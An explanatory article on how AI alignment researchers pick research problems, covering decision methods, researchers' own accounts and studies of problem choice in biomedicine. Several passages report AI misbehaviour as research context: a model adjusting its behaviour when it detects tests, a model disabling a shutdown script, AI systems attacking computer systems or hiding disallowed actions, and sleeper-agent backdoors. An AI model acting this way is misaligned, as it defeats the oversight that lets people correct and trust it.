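# How alignment researchers choose problems and how those methods can mislead

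## What does choosing a research problem involve in AI alignment?

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people overseeing them. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the modern concern back at least to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Researchers in companies, universities, nonprofits and government institutes now work on alignment, and all of them have far more possible problems than they have time to study.

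Alignment researchers use the word "alignment" in different ways, and the meaning they have in mind affects which problems look worth solving. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) separates three uses. Some researchers call a system aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks people set it. Others ask whether a system, once in use, creates or worsens harmful social trends. The oldest use, from around 2016, belongs to people who fear that future systems will pursue goals of their own and escape human control. Cutting a model's hallucinations (its confident false statements) is clear progress for someone who cares about reliable task performance. As Jha and colleagues point out, someone who fears a takeover may count the same work as a step backwards, because it makes systems more competent without making their goals safer.

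### Directions and projects

A research direction is a line of work that can include many projects. In interpretability, for example, researchers try to work out what happens inside a trained model, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers that no person wrote. A project is a bounded piece of work within a direction, usually lasting weeks or months.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a typical project. The interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic already had a tool, the Jacobian lens, for reading which concepts a model represents partway through its computation. The tool averages measurements over many positions in a text, and some positions contribute mostly noise. Kola Ayonrinde led the project, which grouped the model's internal states into clusters, fitted a separate map to each cluster, and learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters.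 In the team's tests, the new version picked up the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning better.

A badly chosen project wastes a few months, but a research direction is harder to leave because researchers build up skills, collaborators and a reputation in it. In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah observes that many people start on a problem more by circumstance than by decision, and then find it hard to move on.

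A portfolio is the distribution of people and money across research directions. A team has one, a funder's grants form one, and the field as a whole has one, whether or not anyone planned it.

### Who chooses

An individual researcher decides which experiment to run next and often which project to take on. Several people share the decisions above that level.

Team leads set a team's research direction, and can redirect many projects at once by changing it. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work, but has shifted over the past year towards research likely to help safety work now or within 6 to 18 months.

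Mentors often choose the problems newcomers work on, because much of the field's training happens in short fellowships where applicants pick from projects that more senior researchers have proposed. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, collected the public project lists of four such programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) and describes the projects as "more like a bet than a menu". Applicants can turn down a project, but the mentors have already judged which problems are likely to be worth pursuing.

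Companies set their teams' goals. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes the team's job as understanding and reducing risks from AI models and developing the ideal persona for Claude, the company's assistant. The team has the persona work because Anthropic has a product.

Funders also choose problems, sometimes reluctantly. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, gave applicants to its AI fellowship a list of promising topics but asked them to think for themselves about which work was most valuable. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano was more direct when he offered his own grants. He wrote in *AI alignment topics* that there will "naturally be a bias towards topics that I consider important".

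AI agents do a growing share of research, but there is little sign that they choose which problems to work on. Kanke (2026) reports in *rTaste* that the evaluation group METR looked at agents inside four leading AI companies in 2026 and found no evidence that any company relied on them to set research agendas or budgets.

### Why a good choice is hard to recognise

Choosing a research problem always involves guessing about the future, and alignment researchers have the added difficulty that the systems they care about most may not exist yet. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned but is still very worried about later ones. For anyone who shares that view, success on today's models is at best indirect evidence about later ones. Research can also be aimed well beyond today's models.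 In *CLR's 2027 SPI agenda plans*, DiGiovanni (2026) plans a year of work on ways for AI systems to bargain with one another that leave no party worse off. His reasons concern what powerful future systems will be able to commit to, and what people might rule out by mistake before then.

*The shortest path between scylla and charybdis* describes two opposite risks for researchers. Very concrete work on present models may not carry over to more advanced ones, and very abstract work may not connect with real systems in time. The right balance depends on what a researcher expects advanced AI to be like, so work that one researcher considers too abstract can seem too concrete to another, and they have no experiment to settle the disagreement.

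The second difficulty is getting feedback. Researchers trying to make a model more capable can train it, test it on a benchmark, adjust and repeat. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that alignment has no equivalent loop, because the feedback that matters is whether a deployed model takes a harmful action, and nobody can safely deploy a dangerous system to find out. Researchers instead use proxies such as behavioural tests, readings of a model's internals and experiments on weaker models.

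Proxies can fail without any outward sign. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes how Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and saw the rate of misaligned behaviour drop to 0%. The model had become better at noticing that it was being tested, and adjusted its behaviour when it did. When Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed the internal pattern associated with noticing a test, the rate rose to about 8%. Without that check, whoever had chosen the training methods would have had good reason to think the methods had worked.

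The DeepMind team chose to spend much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into simpler, more readable parts. The researchers improved the technique's scores on standard metrics but could not say what the improvement meant. When they tried it on practical tasks, several results were poor. They concluded that they had made significant tactical errors and would have gone faster with better measures of progress.

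Alignment researchers do get some feedback, though. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment work resembles ordinary science, where other people can check whether an experiment is sound and whether a hypothesis fits the data. He worries about conceptual research, which people test mainly by thinking about it, and which has a much weaker record of reaching agreement. Researchers can also learn from real incidents. Lindsey mentions some in which AI systems, including Claude, attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions. Such incidents show which problems are real, but they are less useful for showing that a problem has gone away. They also can't show whether last year's choice of problem was better than the alternatives, because nobody tried the alternatives.

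The remaining way to judge a problem is to ask other researchers. Olah defines research taste as, roughly, the ability to choose good problems, and notes that a proper test of an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback a year. One of his remedies is to list ideas and have a respected mentor rate each from 1 to 10. He treats the ratings as an easily obtained proxy for a proper test. The ratings also reproduce the mentor's mistakes. The AI researcher Christian Szegedy, whose reply Olah reprints, said that most of his own research errors came from listening to the criticisms of mentors he respected. Olah saw truth in that but warned about survivorship bias, because people who ignored their mentors and failed are less likely to be giving advice.

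According to Bowkis and colleagues, choosing how to divide effort between research directions is a task that lacks clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that an aether carried light until the Michelson–Morley experiment and then Einstein's work overturned the idea, but alignment researchers may not have as long to correct their mistakes.

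### Hamming's advice

Most advice about choosing important problems goes back to *You and Your Research* (Hamming, 1986), a talk by the mathematician Richard Hamming, who had spent thirty years at Bell Laboratories. Hamming describes joining the chemists' table at lunch and asking what the important problems in their field were. A week or so later, he asked which of those problems they were working on. Eventually he asked why they were doing their work if it was not important and would not lead to anything important, and after that he had to eat elsewhere.

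Hamming's definition of importance is stricter than the anecdote suggests, because a problem counts as important only when somebody has "a reasonable attack" on it. Nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, which would bring a Nobel Prize and any sum of money, because nobody had such an attack. He said that great scientists keep between 10 and 20 important problems in mind and drop everything else when a new idea bears on one. He reserved Friday afternoons for large questions about where his field was going.

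The only evidence for this is Hamming's memory of his colleagues. One of the chemists, Dave McCall, told Hamming months later that he had thought about the question all summer. McCall soon became head of his department, and Hamming never heard of the others at the table again. But McCall also said he had not changed his research, so the question did not lead him to a better problem. And Hamming's measures of success, a promotion and membership of a national academy, reflect the opinions of other researchers.

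### Three formal aids

Hamming relied on judgement to weigh problems. Three formal methods are meant to do part of this with numbers. Suppose a researcher is considering three directions for a year of work: interpretability; scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people check AI work they could not judge unaided; and multi-agent safety, the study of what happens when many AI systems interact.

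A researcher using a weighted score rates each research direction on several criteria, combines the ratings with a fixed formula, and chooses the direction with the highest total. The method comes from multi-criteria decision analysis, which planners and engineers developed for choices such as where to put an airport, when cost, noise and safety favor different sites. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money and work do the most good, popularized a version of it for comparing whole causes. The usual criteria in that version are importance (how much solving the problem would help), tractability (how much progress extra effort buys) and neglectedness (how little effort the problem gets now).

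Value-of-information reasoning is a way to decide whether to find out more before making a choice. A researcher with a year to spend could use the first month for a trial project in scalable oversight. The trial is worthwhile only if some result could change what she does with the other eleven months. The value of the information is how much she can expect the result to improve her decision. The idea is part of statistical decision theory, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer later applied it to business questions, such as how much a firm should pay for a survey before launching a product.

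The third aid is a rule for dividing time between exploring, which means trying options to learn about them, and exploiting, which means working on the one that currently looks best. It comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among several slot machines with unknown payout rates. With each pull, the gambler may win money and also learns something about that machine. William Thompson studied a version in 1933 with medical treatments in mind, and Herbert Robbins gave the problem its modern form in 1952. The researcher can treat her year as twelve pulls, one a month, and ask when to stop switching problems.

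### Average and marginal value

All of these methods need some estimate of what a direction is worth, and "worth" can mean two different things. The average value of a direction is the total good its researchers do, divided by their number. The marginal value is what one more person would add, given what the others are already doing. If V(n) stands for the total value that n researchers produce, the average is V(n)/n and the marginal value of the next arrival is V(n+1) − V(n). With invented figures, her three options might look like this:

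| Direction | Researchers now | Total value | Average value | What one more adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 40 | 400 | 10 | 2 |
| Scalable oversight | 15 | 120 | 8 | 3 |
| Multi-agent safety | 4 | 24 | 6 | 5 |

Interpretability has the highest average value of the three directions, but she would add the least there. The 40 people already working on it have taken the most promising projects, while multi-agent safety still has good projects that nobody has taken. Average value is useful for deciding whether anyone should work on interpretability at all, but she needs the marginal value, which is how much one more person would add. So does a funder with one more salary to pay for. When returns diminish in this way, the field gains whenever someone moves from a direction where they add less to one where they would add more, until the marginal values are about equal.

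A direction with few researchers is not always the better choice. Suppose a direction needs shared software that takes three people to build, and produces nothing useful without it. One or two researchers produce 0 units of useful work, and three produce 9. The third person to join adds 9, although the average is only 3 per person, but someone who joins an empty direction adds nothing until two others join.

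Marginal value also depends on who is choosing. The DeepMind team attributes its change of course partly to comparative advantage, since its members look for neglected areas of safety research where their interpretability skills give them an edge. A theorist with the same options could rightly choose a different area.

Some researchers distrust this way of thinking. A commenter on *a pragmatic vision for interpretability* complained that a generation of safety researchers had acquired "a very marginalist mindset", and that people who must explain in advance how their work will pay off rarely make great discoveries. Newton, for example, could not have said what mechanics would be for. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from marginal improvements. They disagreed about whether to aim for small gains or large ones, which calculating marginal value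 doesn't settle, because a person who founds a new science has an enormous marginal value. But that value is hard to estimate beforehand, so a researcher who fills in the last column of the table with only the figures she can defend will tend to leave such work out.

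## How do alignment researchers say they pick their problems?

A few alignment researchers have explained how they choose what to work on, mostly in interviews and forum posts. Nearly all of them want early evidence and criticism from colleagues. They disagree about whether a project should start with a problem or with a promising experiment.

### Problem first or experiment first

In *How I select alignment research projects* (2024), Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, told Henry Sleight and Mikita Balesni how he chooses projects. Sometimes he works top-down, settling on a problem and then looking for a way to make progress on it. At other times he works bottom-up, starting with a technique that seems to be working or something interesting a model does, and pursuing it while he works out which problem it might help with.

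Perez's example of bottom-up work concerns situational awareness, here meaning a model's ability to tell when it is being trained or tested. He had never ranked the topic against others. He knew that people cared about it, had an idea for a question to put to the models, tried it, and got an interesting result. The topic turned out to matter, because this ability later spoiled Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Perez chose it partly because he heard colleagues discussing it, so they deserve some of the credit.

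A trial like this takes Perez a day or so. He then writes up what he ran and why it might be relevant, shares the document with people inside and outside Anthropic, and decides from their comments whether to go on. He experiments before consulting because he thinks the value of a direction depends so much on its details that people struggle to discuss it in the abstract. For a larger project, he writes two pages on the problem, a possible solution and the experiments he would run. People check the project's importance at that stage only by giving their opinions, and the most relevant reply is often that it wouldn't matter much even if it succeeded completely.

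Many of his projects mix the two approaches. He chose adversarial robustness (making models withstand inputs meant to trick them into misbehaving) top-down, because he expected tricked models to start causing serious harm soon. He used experiments to choose between training the model itself, adding a separate monitor and reading the model's internals. Bottom-up work suits the months after a new model or capability appears, when many easy discoveries remain. Once other people have made them, he would think harder about the problem first.

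Some questions also have no quick experiment. Anthropic's sleeper agents project found that standard safety training can fail to remove hidden bad behaviour from a model. Before the project began, Evan Hubinger spent a week thinking about which kind of failure would be worth demonstrating.

Perez cares a lot about getting experimental results quickly. He is wary of any project where one round of experiments takes more than a day, because he can't run it overnight and read the results in the morning. He also considers a month of setup before the first experiment a red flag. He allows exceptions, and thinks one may have been reinforcement learning from human feedback (training models on people's ratings of their answers), which plausibly took OpenAI's staff many months to get going.

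He has sometimes found a way to speed up a slow project. He was once paying crowd workers to write questions that tested whether models expressed a wish for power, and each round took about a week. One weekend he had a language model write the questions instead, and ended up with hundreds of tests. The tests had been taking about a fifth of his time, but after that weekend he dropped his main project to work on them.

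That story also illustrates his rule for quitting. He thinks the projects that waste the most time are those that make some progress but never enough. Such a project always looks worth continuing compared with doing nothing, so he keeps a few other promising projects in mind and compares it with those.

Balesni pointed out that Perez could make the comparison because he had a second project running. But Perez tells junior researchers not to split their time. He estimates that a newcomer who spends 20 hours a week on a project gets almost nothing done, because reading and meetings take up the time, while one who spends 30 hours gets about ten useful hours. By that estimate, splitting 40 hours equally between two projects produces almost nothing, while spending them all on one produces at least 20 useful hours. He suggests that newcomers learn about alternatives by talking to people, then pause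 their project for a week to test any that look good enough.

He warns newcomers that a purely bottom-up approach will probably work less well for them unless a mentor supplies the direction. But he closes by saying that bottom-up work is underrated, because he has watched many junior researchers spend a month reading when they could have run an experiment in an hour. Newcomers can follow both pieces of advice by experimenting within a direction their mentor picks, though this leaves the harder choice to the mentor.

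### Would someone else have done it?

One commenter on the interview thought Perez was a poor model. The commenter described his method as working forward from whatever seems quick and easy while paying attention to what other people talk about. The commenter argued that this would reliably produce publications and get people talking, but would have almost no counterfactual impact because someone else would probably have done something similar.

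Perez said in the interview that true duplication is rare. He recommends talking for half an hour with any group doing similar work, and expects that the group will almost always be solving a somewhat different problem. If the problem is the same, he thinks the groups should join up or one should leave it to the other. He says he is pleased when another team takes on a good idea, because he can then do something else.

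This is weak evidence against the commenter, because two teams can approach a question differently and still teach the field the same thing. Researchers also can't find out by discussing their current projects who else would have started the same work next year.

Perez replied to the criticism by explaining when his advice applies. He believes several existing research agendas are promising but have too few people working on them, so a fast team could double the amount of good work on one. He said anyone who thinks the existing agendas are poor, or already get more work than they deserve, should ignore his advice. In his view, the disagreement is about whether alignment mainly lacks ideas or people to carry them out. He added that he does sometimes work backwards from problems, as with sleeper agents, and that readers who don't like his research shouldn't take his advice on choosing projects.

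Perez and the commenter could each be right about different research directions. A quick worker adds a lot when researchers have discussed an idea for years and nobody has turned it into an experiment, which Perez thinks is common. The commenter's objection is much stronger when a new model has just come out and hundreds of people are trying the same obvious things on it, which is also when Perez recommends being opportunistic. Being first still has some value then, because the field gets the result a few weeks or months sooner, but no more value than that.

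### Lists for beginners

Newcomers have less judgement to rely on, and some have used checklists. Dane Sherburn, a former MATS fellow, gave eleven questions, published in 2023 as *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects*. He asks whether he can tell a believable story in which the project reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe, and whether he can imagine a result that would change his mind. Most of the other questions are practical, such as whether his mentor could help, whether he can get the data and computing power, and whether the project excites him.

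Only two of Sherburn's eleven questions are about the project's effect on the world: whether it reduces the risk, and whether it could increase the risk by making AI more capable. None is about how many other people are doing the same thing, so a project could pass all eleven and still be open to the objection against Perez.

For the first question, Sherburn also suggests estimating the "microdooms" averted, where one microdoom is a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of catastrophe. A commenter doubted that a solo project could ever avert one, and recalled an estimate that society should pay up to about $100 million to cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points, or $1 million per microdoom. At that price, a three-month project that costs $50,000 is worth doing if it averts a twentieth of a microdoom, a one-in-20-million reduction in risk. Nobody can measure an effect that small, so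 the estimate depends entirely on the researcher's initial account of how the project would help.

In *How (not) to choose a research project* (2022), Garrett, Chu and Johannes describe choosing badly. The three were trainees in the same fellowship, and within three weeks they went through two project ideas and settled on a third. They began by drawing a tree with alignment at the top, the problems that make it hard underneath, and the problems behind those further down. Many branches ended with an important concept, such as agency, that nobody had defined exactly. They decided to look for a general method of finding such definitions and to try it first on simple concepts like roundness. After some reading and a conversation with another researcher, they concluded that the idea was no good.

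Their second idea was to build a better version of information theory. The alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example of how this would help solve alignment, and they didn't have one. Their third was to compare a language model's internal numbers before and after reinforcement learning, hoping to find what makes a model act more like an agent. A commenter expected them to get lost, because training changes a model's skills and goals at the same time and they had no way to tell those changes apart, but this didn't put them off.

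Garrett and colleagues concluded from this that they had been wrong to look for the single most important problem. They couldn't identify it before doing some research, and concentrating on it produced few ideas. They now recommend collecting a set of very important problems and working on whichever one they have a clever idea for, which is close to Hamming's practice.

Their list of heuristics includes a fast feedback loop and experiments that give a "firehose" of information instead of a single yes or no. It also includes the advice not to dodge the hard part of alignment. That advice is difficult to follow alongside the other two heuristics, because the hard part concerns systems that nobody can experiment on yet. The list has no rule for which takes priority.

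When they described the first idea to their mentor, John Wentworth, he called it the best he had heard yet. They took this to mean that the idea was good, but later worked out that theirs was among the first projects from their group he had looked at, and that the others were even worse.

### When to stop

Several researchers also say how soon a project should show results and what should make them leave it.

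| Researcher or team | When to expect some evidence | What prompts a change |
|---|---|---|
| Perez | Within a day | Another project looks more promising |
| Sherburn | Ideally within the first day or week | He asks at the outset how easy the project would be to leave |
| Google DeepMind's interpretability team | Within two weeks | No useful test of the findings after one extension, itself with a time limit |
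| Olah | Often months, for a full test of an idea | A week or two spent listing alternatives, every one to two years |

The times differ so much because they apply to different decisions. Perez is deciding whether to spend a second day on an experiment. Olah wants researchers who find it hard to leave a direction to ask what they would work on if they were starting from scratch. A researcher could follow both and never make the decisions in between, such as whether to continue a project after four months of mildly encouraging results. Perez's comparison with alternatives is probably the most useful rule there, although it only works if the researcher has looked for alternatives.

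### Research taste

Experienced researchers often say that they use taste rather than rules. Raemon, patrickdward and Robertson, in *Research Taste* (2025), define it as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. People also use the word for smaller judgements, such as whether an odd result deserves a closer look. Researchers can learn to make these fairly quickly, because an experiment often settles them within days, but they get far less practice at choosing whole projects.

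Olah's suggestions in *Research Taste Exercises* are mostly ways to get more practice. A researcher who brainstorms regularly will have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one she tries, and other people will eventually publish some of the rest. Olah recommends that she compare their results with what she expected. Seeing someone else publish her idea can be unpleasant, but it gives her feedback without her having to do the project. He also suggests asking other researchers how they pick problems, and reading the history of science for cases where someone worked on an important direction that contemporaries ignored.

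Another exercise is for researchers to ask where their own community's taste has been wrong over the past few years. Olah thinks a researcher's taste comes largely from advisers and collaborators, which makes it less independent than it feels. If ten people in one office find a project exciting, they may have picked up their enthusiasm from the same two senior colleagues. Perez describes the same influence as an advantage, since working at Anthropic has drawn him towards interesting problems.

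Nearly all of these accounts mention excitement. Sherburn and the three trainees list it, and Olah advises researchers not to force themselves to work on something dull even if it seems more important, because the work will suffer. He says that ideally the problems a researcher thinks are most important also come to feel the most exciting. Until then, following excitement means choosing a less important problem in order to do better work, and none of them says how much less important it can be.

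Some of the people whose replies Olah collected would move more slowly than Perez. Andy Matuschak warned against carrying out an idea as soon as it looks feasible, because he can often find a deeper version if he waits. The computer scientist Boaz Barak likes projects that take 80% of the work to reach 20% of the goal, by which he means problems that isolate the main obstacle, even if solving them won't sound impressive. Most such projects would fail a one-day trial.

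### Two teams change course

Most of this advice dates from 2021 to 2024, and some of it aged quickly. Perez thought for a time that earlier papers had little to offer alignment, then found much relevant work on robustness. Balesni explained that the field had grown, so anyone starting a project now had dozens of posts and papers to read first. The models have also changed, so researchers can now study scheming, cheating and awareness of being tested in released models, whereas earlier researchers mostly had to argue about whether such things would happen. Since 2025, two of the best-known interpretability teams have changed their priorities and published their reasons.

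Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to aim for a nearly complete account of how a neural network works. In *a pragmatic vision for interpretability* (December 2025), the team says this goal still feels far out of reach. Its methods for breaking a model into readable parts leave errors that show no sign of going away. When researchers disable one component, others can compensate, which makes the results harder to interpret. The behaviour that now matters most involves long chains of reasoning and the use of outside tools, which most existing techniques handle badly.

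The team also wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and it gives extra weight to the next two to five in case very capable AI arrives that soon. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models fully when Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025, some months before the announcement. In a talk that December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for tying the research to tasks that test whether it works.

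Under the new approach, the team picks a "North Star", an intermediate goal on the way to safe advanced AI, and then a proxy task that researchers can attempt on today's models. For instance, the North Star might be to stop future models from behaving differently in tests, and the proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in one current model. To check a proxy, the team asks whether success would make them believe they were closer to the North Star. A detector that catches a model only when it writes "I should lie now" would score perfectly on some tests but miss any model that hides its intent to lie.

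The team also tries the simplest method first, even when that means not using its speciality of studying models' internals. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that the model was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied, so they didn't need to examine its internals.

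Anthropic's team, led by Jack Lindsey, has moved in a similar direction, though the reasons Lindsey gave in December 2026 have more to do with demand for the work. People who monitor models mostly read what the models write, including their reasoning, and this method is becoming less reliable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their thinking without writing it down, someone has to inspect their internals directly. Anthropic also needs people to investigate real incidents, which often depends on finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

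The two teams were in close contact, so they didn't reach this conclusion independently. DeepMind's main example of good practice was the Anthropic team's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Lindsey helped the DeepMind researchers describe how his approach differed from theirs. He likes to use a concrete task as a final check but is wary of letting one guide the research. One of his projects began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before they found a pattern in the model's internals that seemed to correspond to the character. The pattern gave them something to test, such as whether strengthening it would make the model harder to trick.

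The DeepMind team thinks Lindsey's group can work this way because it has excellent taste and is among the first to study the internals of each new Anthropic model, where there is nearly always something to find. The team doubts many of its readers are in that position and advises them to set time limits.

Other researchers object to the whole change. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability is slow and resource-intensive, so work that has to compete with simpler methods on practical tasks will survive only if it outperforms them, whether or not it explains anything. The commenter who brought up Newton in reply to *a pragmatic vision for interpretability* also objected to considering only plans expected to work within ten years.

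The DeepMind team answers that a task can itself measure understanding. In one exercise, researchers gave a model a hidden goal, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. This answers the critic's objection when someone already knows what question to ask, but it is a weaker answer to the Newton example. The team accepts that full reverse-engineering is still a reasonable bet for some people.

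### Advice from people who succeeded

Nearly all of this advice comes from researchers with good jobs and well-known results, looking back on what they did. Perez remembers the weekend when a language model wrote his tests. Other researchers have presumably dropped a main project after an exciting weekend and regretted it, but nobody interviewed them about how to choose. The three trainees are a partial exception because they wrote about ideas that failed, but they were only three weeks into the programme, too early to know whether their third idea was any better.

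Researchers also tidy up their accounts of how they chose a problem. The DeepMind team uses the Sonnet 4.5 work as an example of a focused project that moves from a goal to a task and then to a method. Later in the same post, it says the work began when someone wondered what would happen if they pushed the model towards believing it was in real use. Both descriptions may be fair, but whether a newcomer planned carefully or played around would depend on which one they copied.

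None of these researchers could compare similar people who chose their projects in different ways. Perez works quickly, has capable colleagues and had early access to strong models. Any of those might explain his record better than his habit of running the experiment first.

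## How do scientists in other fields choose problems?

Nobody seems to have studied how large numbers of alignment researchers choose their problems, but sociologists and economists have studied how other scientists do, mostly in biology and medicine. They can check what scientists say against millions of papers and grant applications, which show what they actually worked on.

### What scientists say

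Around 1980, the sociologists Lawrence Busch, William Lacy and Carolyn Sachs surveyed American agricultural scientists about how they chose research problems. Of the 1,876 scientists they wrote to, 1,431 replied, rating 21 possible reasons on a scale from 1 to 7. Enjoying that kind of research had the highest average rating (5.86), followed by importance to society (5.59) and having the right facilities (5.24). Funding ranked ninth, whether the topic was "hot" ranked fifteenth, and colleagues' approval ranked eighteenth.

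Few people like to admit that they follow fashion, so the low ratings for hot topics and approval are hard to trust. The high rating for importance is also doubtful. Scientists who rated importance highly also tended to rate clear results and a marketable product highly, and as a group they cared less about improving communities or living standards. Some may have considered a problem important because it was likely to produce something usable.

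In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered a nationally representative sample of academics an imaginary grant, varied its size and length at random, and asked how it would change their research. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not other respondents. Longer and larger grants both made researchers less concerned with speed, which suggests that scientists race one another partly for funding. The answers are still hypothetical, but respondents didn't have to know their own motives to give useful ones.

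### Familiar and unfamiliar chemicals

*Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013) uses about 6.5 million abstracts of biomedical papers as evidence of what scientists do. The US National Library of Medicine had labelled each abstract with the chemicals it concerned. The researchers linked any two chemicals that appeared in the same paper. By 2008 their network had about 181,000 chemicals and 85 million links. An algorithm then grouped chemicals that often appeared together into clusters, which roughly match scientific subfields.

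They could then assign every link in a new paper to one of five strategies:

- **Jump:** at least one of the chemicals is new to the network.
- **New consolidation:** the paper is the first to link two known chemicals from the same cluster.
- **New bridge:** the paper is the first to link two known chemicals from different clusters.
- **Repeat consolidation:** earlier papers have already linked the two chemicals, which share a cluster.
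- **Repeat bridge:** earlier papers have already linked the two chemicals, which come from different clusters.

Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of links were repeats, 12.4% joined known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8% were jumps. These shares barely changed, even as the number of untried links grew from 22 times the number of known ones to 188 times.

Foster and colleagues estimated how strongly scientists favored familiar links by imagining one average scientist who picks at random from everything available. Let R be the number of repeat links on offer (a link that scientists have published 3,000 times counts 3,000 times), N the number of untried links between known chemicals, and J the number of possible jumps. The chance of choosing a repeat is then

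ρR / (ρR + νN + J)

where ρ and ν measure how much the scientist favors repeats and new links over jumps. The researchers looked for the values that best matched the real papers, and found that ρ rose sharply compared with ν. They concluded that scientists were concentrating more and more on what they already knew.

That conclusion is probably too strong. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of chemicals, and most pairs interest no one, so scientists would have had to become far more adventurous just to keep ρ from rising. Links are also a poor measure of decisions. A paper about ten chemicals contains 45 links, and 44 could be familiar even if the researchers did the work for the one new link. So UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) goes too far in describing scientists as six times more likely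 to do "repeat" research. Nobody can count the risky projects that failed and never became papers, either.

### Whether risk pays

Foster and colleagues also compared risk with reward. They divided whole papers into those with a new chemical, those with only a new link, and those with neither, which we call repeats, and averaged the citations each type received in its first three years. A scientist who cares only about citations should judge a project by that average multiplied by the chance that the project leads to a paper. Repeat papers averaged 8.38 citations and new-link papers 11.00, so a new-link project is worth choosing if its chance of success is at least 76% (8.38/11.00) of a repeat project's. The last column below assumes, for illustration, that 80% of repeat projects succeed.

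| Type of paper | Average citations | Success rate needed to match a repeat project |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 8.38 | 80% |
| New link | 11.00 | 61% |
| New chemical | 12.90 | 52% |

Foster and colleagues doubted that risky projects succeed this often, and inferred that a scientist who wanted only citations would stick to repeats. But they had no data on failed projects, so this step is a guess.

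If Foster and colleagues are right, it is odd that scientists take any risks at all. Their explanation is that some scientists occasionally gamble on becoming famous. They collected 241,176 papers by 7,594 winners of 137 prizes and found more jumps and new consolidations than in papers generally. But a prize list leaves out everyone who gambled and lost, so it can't show that gambling is a good idea. They also left open whether the winners took more risks, had more foresight or were just luckier.

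The three-year limit on citations matters too. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, examined every research article from 2001 in the Web of Science, a citation database covering all disciplines. They called a paper novel if it cited journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to unlikely combinations. Highly novel papers were less likely than others to be top-cited in the first few years, but more likely to end up among the 1% most cited. They also tended to appear in less prestigious journals, and their extra citations came from other fields.

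Over a longer period, then, risky work is probably rewarded more than the table suggests. But the three-year figures may be the right ones for a researcher whose contract runs out in three years. She can't wait longer for recognition, and the people deciding whether to renew her contract usually come from her own field, where novel papers had no citation advantage.

### The cost to science

Choosing problems in a way that makes sense for one scientist's career can still slow everyone down. In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (2015), Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues treated science as a series of experiments that uncover a network of links between molecules. They used a supercomputer to test thousands of strategies to find those that would uncover the network with the fewest experiments.

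Rzhetsky and colleagues found that biomedical scientists mostly explored around central, well-known molecules and became more cautious as their fields aged. The most efficient strategies involved taking more risks and trying more distant connections over time, so the gap between actual and efficient choices was widest in mature fields. The researchers also found that discovery would speed up if scientists published more failed experiments, because others could avoid repeating them.

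These results are better evidence of which way scientists err than of how much efficiency they lose. Repetition is waste if the goal is to run the fewest experiments, but scientists also repeat work to catch mistakes and to learn how a known effect behaves under new conditions. A field that followed the most efficient strategy would produce a very large body of findings with many errors in it.

### Why the same genes get studied

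Gene research makes it easier to see why scientists keep returning to the same topics, because biologists have a nearly complete list of human genes and some independent evidence about which ones matter. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) compared genes' importance with the attention they get.

They gathered 430 physical, chemical and biological features for each of 12,948 genes, such as the gene's length and how much protein a cell makes from it. They trained a model on 90% of the genes and used it to predict how many papers scientists had written about each of the rest. The predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.64 with the real one, where 1 would be a perfect match. A model using just 15 of the features did almost as well, at 0.61. Biologists had already suspected that each of those 15 affects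 how easy a gene is to study with traditional methods.

Those early methods had a lasting effect. The 16% of genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 still accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. When Stoeger and colleagues added to the model how much scientists had published about each gene's counterparts in other species, such as mice and flies, the correlation rose to 0.87. A gene that was easy to detect decades ago is still the easier choice because it now has a literature to build on and ready-made laboratory materials.

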